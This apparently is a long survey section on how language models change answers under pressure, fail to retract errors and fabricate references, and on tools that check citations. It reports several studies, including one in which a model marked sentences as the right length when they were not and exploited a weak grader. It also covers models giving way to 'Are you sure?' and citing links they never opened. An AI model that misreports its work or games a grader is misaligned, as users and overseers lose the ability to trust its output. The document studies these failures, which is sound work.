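When asked "Are you sure?", models on average abandoned 36% of their wrong answers and 25% of their right ones, so a changed answer is only weak evidence of an error. Pushing harder raises both rates. GPT-4 did better than average, changing 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones across all the challenges. But about 88% of its first answers were right, so most of its changes would still have replaced a right answer.

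Accuracy fell most on legal questions, by 30 points. These were yes-or-no questions, and about 95% of GPT-4's changes were from no to yes, while the smallest Llama 2 model almost always changed from yes to no. When a user asks "Are you sure?" about whether a court case exists, the chatbot's reply may therefore depend more on its habits than on the facts.

All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, and their losses varied widely, with Claude 1.3 losing 35 points and PaLM 2 losing 5.5. There is little reason to expect a 2026 model to match these figures. The team also cut the loss of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model by 60% by training it on artificial conversations of this kind.

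### Errors that a model could recognise but leaves standing

A model that gives in too easily to pressure may also fail to take back a false answer when nobody objects. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied this second problem, which they call a failure of retraction. To make sure the model knew better, they kept only wrong answers that it contradicted when asked about them separately, as in the earlier example of Hillary Clinton's birthplace. They then gave the model the question and the false answer, as if it had just written that answer, and let it continue.

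The three models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, took back at most about a quarter of these false answers. On questions that named a celebrity's lesser-known parent and asked for the celebrity, two of them took back 3% or less. Most of the retractions were justified. Llama 3.1 took back 26% of its false answers to the questions about birthplaces and professions, and 90% of its retractions there were correct. An unprompted retraction is therefore worth taking seriously, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that an answer is correct.

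To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones on unrelated trivia. On the new questions, the probe was poor at predicting whether an answer was true but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. They call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief. While the model is producing "Hillary Clinton", its activations look much as they do for a true answer, regardless of what it would say if asked where she was born. When the researchers shifted the activations in the direction the probe associates with false answers, the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers, both right and wrong. Shifting them the other way brought retractions close to zero.

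Llama 3.1 left many false answers unretracted partly because it ended its reply straight after the name about 74% of the time. Adding the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to go on and describe the person, raised the share of false answers it retracted from 26% to 57%.

Llama 3.1 was too reluctant to retract false answers before training, and training helped considerably. After the researchers taught it to add "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", it rejected 85% of the false answers about birthplaces and professions, and 78% of the answers it rejected were false. If about half of the test answers were false, as the other results imply, the trained model also rejected roughly 24% of its correct answers, compared with about 3% before training.

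Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated a different part of the problem by placing the same mistake in two positions. In one condition the user's message contains the error, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same words stand at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Everything else is identical. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

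1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A value of 0 means that the model recovers equally well in both positions, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own text. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. Two commercial models that could be tested the same way, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.525 and 0.414.

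Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could fix these mistakes. Tsui traces the failure to the example conversations that developers use to train chatbots, which rarely show someone making a mistake and correcting it. In most of the collections he examined, the typical example had no word like "wait" or "however" in it, whereas examples written by reasoning models had dozens. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on about 5,300 examples containing corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

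This suggests a simple way to check references: open a new conversation and paste the list in as somebody else's work. It probably helps much less than the 64.5% figure implies, because Tsui inserted most of the mistakes artificially, and models more easily notice mistakes they would not have made themselves. When he used real model errors in mathematics and matters of fact, presenting them as the user's led models to catch only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He says the 64.5% figure measures a controlled design, not how often models fail in use. The small gain fits the earlier finding that reviewing finished work in a new session is barely better than reviewing it in the same one.

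### Training a model to report its own faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make this kind of self-report routine. When asked, a version of GPT-5 Thinking follows its main answer with a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or hard judgement calls. In training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a shortcut.

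In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences as if they were the right length. In its confession, it reported that the answer had failed this instruction. OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, while the confessions became more accurate, apparently because a plain admission was the easiest way to score well.

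Across tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination, OpenAI reports a 4.4% average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved, so it doesn't imply a detection rate of more than 95%. If a model misbehaved in a fifth of the cases, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess in 22% of those.

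OpenAI reports that when confessions missed a fault, it was nearly always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. A confession is good at revealing that a model cut a corner, such as citing a paper it never opened. It could also reveal a guess, if the model reports its uncertainties accurately. But it won't reveal an invented book that the model always credits to the same plausible authors, because the model fails to recognise the error in both the answer and the confession.

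Training the same model both to answer and to confess also risks making its ordinary answers worse, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026). The paper's method puts the reviewer in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is on only for the review, so training the reviewer cannot change the answers. The paper also describes 2025 work by Li and colleagues, who taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models then more readily admitted to hidden objectives. That is encouraging for honesty in general, but a model can still admit a mistake only if it has some sign that it made one.

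### Bringing in another model

A second model seems to avoid these difficulties, since it didn't write the draft and was trained on somewhat different data. How much it helps depends on how independent its errors are of the first model's.

Huang and colleagues repeated a published experiment in which three copies of ChatGPT answer an arithmetic problem, read each other's answers and revise their own. One round of this debate, which takes six answers in total, raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.2%, but taking the most common of six independent answers gave 85.3%. A second round brought the total to nine answers and scored 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a vote among nine independent answers. The copies had no knowledge to teach each other, so the benefit came from having several answers, and voting made better use of them than debate did.

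For different models, a small calculation is useful. Suppose that two checkers each miss a share m of the false references, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if these are independent to 1 if the checkers always miss the same ones. The share that gets past both is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each checker misses 30% of errors, two independent checkers together miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 19.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

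Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

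Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would pick the same wrong one more than the third of the time that random choice would produce. Still, 60% is high, and tempting options alone don't easily explain the pattern across models. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, as did models of similar size or design. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

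The most accurate models also made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that when both models in an average pair are wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while sharing a developer adds only about two percentage points. Two leading chatbots are each less likely to be wrong, but when both are wrong, one is less likely to catch the other's mistake because they are more likely to have made the same one.

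A model used as a judge tends to accept errors that it shares. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each company grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A checker like this would miss shared errors and flag correct claims that only the better model had learned.

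None of these questions were about references, which differ in a helpful way because a wrong author list isn't one of three or nine options. If two models are each asked who wrote an invented paper, they are unlikely to give the same names unless the title points to them. So the indirect question should work well across models, while a direct question loses that advantage. A second model also doesn't help with a real paper that appeared after both models' training cutoffs.

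### Four chatbots and a brief

In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon (2025) reports that Amir Mostafavi, a Los Angeles lawyer, used ChatGPT to improve his brief in an appeal about unpaid wages and commissions, then checked it with Claude, Gemini and Grok. James Mixon is the managing attorney of the appeal court district that decided the case.

According to the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false, and the reply brief contained many more. Three independent checkers that each missed 30% of the false quotations would have let through fewer than 3% of them. The brief was run through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but they did not act as three independent checks on its quotations.

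Most of the errors that got through were false quotations from real cases. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on a rule about repeated motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial), but the real opinion never mentions summary judgment. It quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that opinion. Only a few cases, apparently including *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, did not exist. A chatbot asked whether *Schimmel v. Levin* is a real case could have correctly answered yes. To catch the false quotation from memory, it would have needed to recall the wording of an obscure opinion well enough to rule the quotation out.

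It is unclear what Mostafavi asked the three chatbots to do, or whether any of them could search the web or a legal database, so the case doesn't show what an unaided second model can detect. Mixon's conclusion that "AI cannot verify AI" goes further than the evidence, because a program that could open the opinions and search them for the quoted sentences would have found most of the problems. The court faulted Mostafavi for not reading the cases and imposed a $10,000 penalty. Mondaq's *California Appellate Courts Remind Practioners to Avoid Citing AI Hallucinations* quotes his admission that he "did not manually verify" the material. The judges published their opinion as a warning that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified.

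Steven Feldman, who defended the company Affable Avenue in a New York trademark case, was warned more than once, and his client suffered the consequences. In June 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain his brief, and he promised new safeguards. *Counsel, You've Suddenly Gone All Literary on Me* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his promise of "database reconciliation procedures" that would resolve discrepancies by consulting "archival legal resources", which Failla remarked most lawyers simply call "conducting legal research".

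The false citations continued. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* counts three filings with cases that don't exist or quotations credited to the wrong source. On 5 February 2026 Failla struck out Affable Avenue's submissions and entered default judgment against it, so the company lost without a decision on the merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) quotes her finding that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had stopped Feldman from filing "unchecked, AI-generated submissions", and that only a few of the answers he gave in person were true. She did not object to lawyers using AI for research, but she faulted him for refusing to verify the results. The case is therefore good evidence that a promise to check is unreliable, but it shows little about how well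 any AI checker works.

One of Feldman's errors would have gotten past a fairly good checker. In an August 2025 memo, after the promise of new procedures, he cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the District*. Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* reports that he told the judge he had meant *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender* and called the mistake a clerical error. The Comcast case is a real case from a federal court in Washington, so a model asked whether it exists should answer yes.

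## Looking references up in databases and on the web

Most lookup-based checks follow the same steps:

1. Split the citation into fields: title, authors, year, venue and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that publishers register for an article).
2. Search one or more indexes for the identifier or the title.
3. Choose the closest record.
4. Compare the citation with that record field by field.
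5. Decide whether the citation is right, has a metadata error or is fabricated.

Small choices in this sequence determine which bad references get through. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes a check of 136,471 articles that began with the DOI. If the DOI existed in Crossref, the main registry of scholarly DOIs, the program did not search for the title, even if the DOI belonged to another work. Topaz's audit of biomedical papers was stricter on this point. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the audit's program compared the record behind each identifier with the citation. It then filtered the mismatches and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for those that remained. The audit counted a work missing from all four as fabricated, and a work found under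 a different identifier as a reference error. The system's precision was 91%.

Matching titles alone also lets many fakes through. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 hallucinated references in computing education papers. Thirteen matched no publication, but the other 17 each combined a real title with false details, including at least some invented authors. The audit by Zhao and colleagues, which checked only titles, would have accepted those 17.

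A language model can help with most of these steps, but it is a poor source for the correct details. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search. The five released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references and got only 31.8% right in every field. The typical metadata error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. Such a model could reject a correct author list because it differs from the one it recalls. If both author lists are in the prompt, the model can compare them without recalling the authors. As with the indirect question, a model also handles harmless variants such as "et al." better than simple text matching does.

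### CiteCheck, step by step

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work this way. Fixed rules split the citation into fields, and a language model takes over only when the rules can't find the main ones. The program then checks up to five sources. If the citation has an arXiv identifier, the program can look that up first. It then searches by title in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. If none of these gives an acceptable match, GPT-5.4 searches the web.

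To judge whether a title is close enough, the program puts both titles in lower case, removes the punctuation and computes

similarity(a, b) = max(0, (1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)) × 100)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the titles in characters, and lev(a, b) is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. For example, GPT-4 invented the textbook *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, which passed the indirect question with a perfect score. The real title has 35 characters and the invented one has 55, so the distance is 20 and the similarity is (1 − 20/55) × 100, or about 64. If the program's minimum similarity is below 64, it retrieves the real textbook, finds the extra words in the invented title and flags the reference. If the minimum is higher and no other source has a match,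 the program flags the reference and reports that it found nothing.

The closest record is only a candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the fields of the citation and of the record and gives a score from 0 to 10. On the scale in its prompt, 8 or 9 allows for harmless variations, 6 or 7 means small errors such as a year that is off by one or two, and 4 or 5 means several wrong authors or a partly changed title. A score of 2 or 3 means a different or heavily corrupted paper, and 0 or 1 a complete fabrication. Code turns the score into a label:

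- 7.25 or more: exact
- from 1.25 up to 7.25: minor (a metadata error)
- below 1.25: major (a fabricated reference)

Khajavi and colleagues chose these cutoffs by trying every pair, in steps of 0.25, on 190 citations kept out of the final test. The resulting labels differ from the wording of the prompt, since a citation that scores 2 or 3 for describing "a different paper" is labeled "minor". Because the score is separate from the label, someone working in another field could choose new cutoffs without running the searches again.

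The table applies these rules to two of the team's own examples. The team published the citations without scores, so the scores here are inferred from the scale.

| Step | Metadata error | Fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Ribeiro, M., 2020, "Observational Constraints on the Dark Energy Equation of State", with the last digit of the arXiv identifier one too high | Tavern & Reddington, 2017, "Assessing Gravitational Anomalies in Cosmic Webs via Multi-Dimensional Tensor Analysis", with an identifier that mixes arXiv's old and new formats |
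| Look up the identifier | Leads to another paper, whose title doesn't match | Leads nowhere |
| Search for the title | Finds Ribeiro's paper of 2019, similarity 100 | Finds nothing close in the indexes or on the web |
| Compare | Year and identifier slightly off, so 6 or 7 | No record, or an unrelated one, so 0 or 1 |
| Label | Minor | Major |

A program that relied on the identifier would have compared Ribeiro's citation with the wrong paper and labeled the citation fabricated. Conversely, some fabricated citations carry the identifier of a real paper. In these cases, CiteCheck calls the model again to review the original verdict, with instructions that a matching identifier is not enough.

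### The same models with and without search

Khajavi and colleagues tested the tool on 982 citations from nine subfields of physics. They left 356 unchanged and had GPT-4o-mini alter one to three details in 300 and rewrite the other 326 to cite papers that don't exist. They ran the final test on the 792 citations they hadn't used to set the cutoffs.

The team's main measure is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so each label counts equally regardless of how many citations have it. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the detection rate. The team also gave the same task directly to three models, with and without web search, and with and without 27 labelled examples in the prompt.

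| Macro-F1 (%) | Memory only | Web search | Memory and examples | Web search and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 73.1 | 67.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 | 81.2 | 73.7 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.1 | 78.3 | 62.2 | 79.3 |

CiteCheck reached 88.7 without any examples. Web search alone added between 10 and 23 points for each model, while examples alone added between 5 and 7. Gemini, the weakest from memory, gained the most and overtook GPT-5.4. The F1 scores for each label show where an outside source helps:

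| F1 (%) | Exact | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, memory only | 65.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web search | 77.5 | 74.3 | 91.6 |
| CiteCheck | 86.1 | 81.7 | 98.3 |

Claude was already fairly good at identifying fabricated references from memory. It was much worse at catching metadata errors, and search helped most with those. A model can recognize a title as unfamiliar without search, but it has to remember a particular paper well to notice a wrong year.

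The fabricated references in this test were probably easier to catch than the ones chatbots invent unprompted, which have more plausible names and titles. The prompt told GPT-4o-mini to blend two subfields and include at least one made-up name, which produced titles such as "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method" by Farnsworth and Qanzar. The physics citations were also easier to check because 85% of them led to arXiv, which is free to search. Khajavi and colleagues expect the method to work in other fields but acknowledge that it may do worse where indexes are less complete.

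It is less clear which part of CiteCheck produced its lead over Claude with web search. When the team removed web search and kept the databases, macro-F1 fell to 81.7, almost the same as Claude's 81.2 with web search and no databases. Databases and web search therefore seem to complement each other, though the team warns that the experiments don't isolate the effect of the databases. Removing the extra review of suspicious identifiers lowered the score by 4 points.

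The program found no record for 195 of the 982 citations, but 326 were fabricated. It therefore returned real records for at least 131 fabricated references, and in the comparison step the model had to recognise that the record and the reference didn't match. Fabricated references took the longest to look up, averaging 13.0 seconds compared with 6.3 for correct ones, because the program usually had to try more sources before giving up. At the overall average of 8.7 seconds, looking up 40 references would take about six minutes, plus the time for the model's comparisons.

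### Scoring the fields with a formula

The AtomGPT reference checker uses a language model only to split the citation into fields and leaves the comparison to arithmetic. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, explain that it retrieves candidates from Semantic Scholar and gives each a score of

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

Each term runs from 0 to 100, and the author term is the percentage of cited surnames that appear in the record. The reference gets the score of its best-scoring candidate. A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated".

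Neralla and colleagues tested the tool on 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had found the citations and checked them by hand. The tool labeled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. The author names were a stronger sign of fabrication than the titles, with an average score of 8 out of 100 compared with 62.

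The formula gives the most weight to the title. A perfect title match is worth 60 points by itself, so the tool can never label a reference with a real title and an invented author list "likely hallucinated". In *Testing Our Foundations*, references with a real title and false details were more common than wholly invented ones. When the tool can't read a field, it also gives that field the title's score. One of the six misses had a perfect title, a third of its authors right and no readable journal, which gives 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3, or "verified". Two others had no readable authors. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving the authors more weight, or letting a bad author match override the other fields.

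Every citation in the test was fake, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the false positive rate is unknown. Semantic Scholar limits how many requests it answers, and a search that returns nothing scores zero, so a failed search would have counted as a detection on this set.

The same limitation applies to an even better result from the CiteTracer pipeline. In *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), it labelled as hallucinated 796 of the 807 citations that the chairs of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, had identified as fabrications. It put the other 11 in a separate category for doubtful cases, which is useful because failing to find a work is weaker evidence of fabrication than finding that the citation leads to a different work. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the judge, a model allowed up to three web searches per citation, must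 likewise answer "unverifiable" unless it finds positive evidence that the citation is real or fake. Khajavi and colleagues instead told the models they compared with CiteCheck to treat anything they couldn't find as a fabrication, so genuine works missing from an index could be wrongly flagged.

### CiteAudit and real reference lists

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of checking references among five programs. One reads the reference list from the pages of a PDF. Another compares each entry with references the system has already verified. If there is no match, a third searches the web, opens the top results and collects evidence, and a fourth, the judge (Gemini 3 Flash), compares the evidence with the citation. Citations that fail this test go to the fifth program, which fetches records from Google Scholar, publishers and preprint servers for a second judgement.

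The judge labels a citation "fake" if any of its title, authors, venue or identifier does not match the evidence, allowing for variants such as a preprint that later appeared in a journal. The label therefore covers metadata errors as well as fabricated references. The store of verified references may let some metadata errors through. An entry counts as verified if its numerical representation is at least 0.92 similar to one in the store, and a citation with one altered author could be that similar to the correct version.

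Shi and colleagues tested the system on two sets of references. The generated set has 3,586 genuine references from official bibliographies and 2,500 that the team corrupted in controlled ways. The real-world set has 2,889 genuine and 467 faulty references from actual manuscripts. The rates below come from their counts.

| Checker | Detection rate, generated | False positive rate, generated | Detection rate, real-world | False positive rate, real-world |
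|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

GPTZero's detection rate was consistent across the two sets, which the team takes as evidence that the generated errors are realistic. False alarms differed sharply, though, with GPT-5.2 wrongly flagging none of the genuine references in the generated set but 1,379 of those in the real-world set. The most likely reason is that official bibliography entries are tidy, whereas reference lists in manuscripts have abbreviations, missing fields and stray formatting. Testing on clean entries can make a checker look far more usable than it is.

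Some of CiteAudit's advantage over the commercial models may come from searching more reliably. CiteAudit searches whenever its store has no match. When Shi and colleagues tried commercial models in their web interfaces, they found that the models did not reliably search even when told to, and that it was hard to trace where their evidence came from.

### Five free tools on the same references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found 33 with problems, including wrong authors, broken DOIs and untraceable works.

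| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The three tools with the highest detection rates also flagged between 39% and 51% of the genuine references. HalRef flagged genuine references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags did not help identify bad references in these documents. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document, so the ranking could easily change on another set of documents.

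Badalova and Mayr trace the failures to causes that have little to do with language models' knowledge:

- **Extraction errors.** Tools misread references in PDF files, and some are sensitive to how a bibliography file is formatted. HalRef expects papers in the two-column style of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). A title with a missing word may then fail to match its own record.
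- **Incomplete records.** The database entry may lack a DOI or an author, or describe a different version of the work.
- **Thin coverage.** HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of three databases, the ACL's own archive, arXiv and DBLP, which is too narrow for many reference lists.
- **Technical limits.** Databases restrict how many requests they accept, and some tools need extra software that users must set up correctly.

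They advise using the tools for a first screening and checking every flagged reference by hand.

### How a model with search still goes wrong

People are more likely to ask a chatbot with web search than to install any of these tools, and the chatbot usually decides whether to search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions, half of them about news from two days in November 2025, which the models could not have learned in training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions. Mistral Small searched on 20%, although it answered 38 of those 39 questions correctly.

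The wording of the question also mattered. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent". On those, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching when necessary, and on the rest they scored about 0.57. The models did not all receive the same instructions, so the differences between them are less certain than the effect of the wording. A question about a 2014 journal article isn't about anything recent, so a model might well answer it from memory. Someone checking references should tell the model to search and then check whether it did.

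A model that searches the web may not read the pages it finds. In one example from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), the user asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none and said yes, citing an old page on PayPal's site, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The team tested 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its normal web search, answered 54% of the time from snippets alone (the few lines of text that a search engine shows for each result).

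In a controlled version with seven model set-ups, answers from snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Search still raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points. But snippets are a particular problem for references because they often omit the full author list, where the errors tend to be.

A model can also endorse an outdated claim after reading the right page. When the team put the right Wikipedia page into the prompt, Google's Gemma 4 stopped endorsing outdated claims about athletes' clubs (0 of 50, down from 14), but the smaller Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters still endorsed 8 of 49. Inside Qwen3, the new club often led in the later stages of processing until the remembered one overtook it just before the answer. Search can also cause a model to drop a correct answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat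 a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which this happened after a search returned a wrong identifier or nothing at all.

Some models with web search still invent the addresses of their sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links from ten such systems, mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the links failed to open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed. The team then gave three newer models a program that tests links, and the share of broken links in their answers fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same program but kept proposing links that the program had reported as broken, in some cases for 14 rounds. A working link shows only that some page exists at that address.

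A web page found in a search may repeat a fabricated reference. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes a paper that doesn't exist but had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its entry was marked "[CITATION]", meaning that it existed only because other papers cited the work. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper was real and pointed to a page from another journal that had only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the fake, but its answer changed with the prompt. Some of the papers citing the fake are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so people may have started the error.

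It may be fairly common for several papers to repeat the same fabricated citation. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) notes that Xu and colleagues found one in 16 independent papers. A model that counts mentions would treat those 16 papers as strong confirmation that the cited work exists. It is safer to accept only evidence of the work itself, such as the publisher's page, the full text or a DOI record that matches the citation, and to ignore other papers' reference lists. Tay notes that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create entries for works they can't match, which makes them safer to search here than Google Scholar.

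Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind avoid most of these problems by never letting the model write a reference. As Tay explains, the program retrieves records and labels them [R1], [R2] and so on, and the model puts only the labels in its answer. Ordinary code then checks that each label belongs to a retrieved record and prints the reference from that record. Tay ran 100 references from the two tools through an automatic checker. It matched 93 and flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty metadata, such as a missing DOI or a title that had lost a word. The method still depends on the quality of the index, so if a fake paper gets into OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, the code will print a reference to that too.

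## False alarms, and which checkers are usable

Two of the free tools that Badalova and Mayr compared flagged about half of the genuine references. Someone has to check every flag, so such a tool saves little work. *HALLMARK*, the benchmark that asks GPT-5.1 and other models the direct question, uses a single set of references to measure false alarms from language models working from memory, models with database access, and programs that use no language model.

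### What the benchmark contains

*HALLMARK* has 2,526 bibliography entries, 1,036 of them correct and 1,490 faulty. Nearly all the correct ones describe papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The faulty ones cover 14 types of error, which the team sorted by how much work a person needs to find them:

- **Easy:** a DOI that leads nowhere, an invented venue, placeholder authors such as "John Doe", or a year in the future.
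- **Medium:** a real paper with another paper's authors, the wrong conference or only some of its authors; real authors with an invented title; a real DOI with invented details; a preprint cited as a conference paper; or details merged from several papers.
- **Hard:** a title that is one or two words off, a wholly invented but realistic entry, or a preprint with the wrong venue and year.

A program made most of the faulty entries by altering real ones. GPT-5.1 wrote some of the others, and 108 come from documented cases in published papers.

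Twelve models judged each entry from memory. The team also tested a program that only checks whether the DOI exists, models allowed up to five lookups per entry, and a two-stage system. The rates below are for the main public set of 606 faulty and 513 correct entries, leaving out those on which a model answered "uncertain".

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
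| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater (fixed rules, no language model) | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Two-stage system with Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Opus 4.7 detected the same share of faulty entries, but DeepSeek flagged more than four times as many genuine ones. Four small versions of Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did even worse. They flagged at least 94% of the genuine entries, so their flags carried almost no information.

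These rates can vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt. The team ran Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026 with the same model name, prompt and settings. Its detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6% and its false positive rate from 7.2% to 15.4%, presumably because the service behind the name changed. On a sample of 150 entries, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58% to 21% but barely changed the models' ranking.

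The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though more capable models have come out since. None of the three judged the full set. On a sample of 100 entries, with enough room to finish their reasoning, they caught 63% to 70% of the faulty entries and flagged at most one of the 30 genuine ones. That is promising, but a model that wrongly flags 10% of genuine entries would still flag none of 30 about 4% of the time. This test counted "uncertain" as "valid", which lowers both rates compared with the table above. On a separate sample of 300 entries, mostly from 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 87% of the faulty entries but wrongly flagged 36% of the genuine ones.

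### Twenty fakes in a thousand references

More than half of the entries in the benchmark are faulty, whereas most reference lists contain few fakes or none. Suppose that a list has 1,000 references and 20 of them are fabricated, a base rate of 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 47.6% of the 20, or about 10, and wrongly flag 5.0% of the 980 genuine references, or 49. The same calculation for the others gives:

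| Checker | Fakes caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 16 | 50 | 25% |
| Two-stage system | 20 | 36 | 35% |

The ratio of correct flags to false alarms is

(detection rate / false positive rate) × (b / (1 − b))

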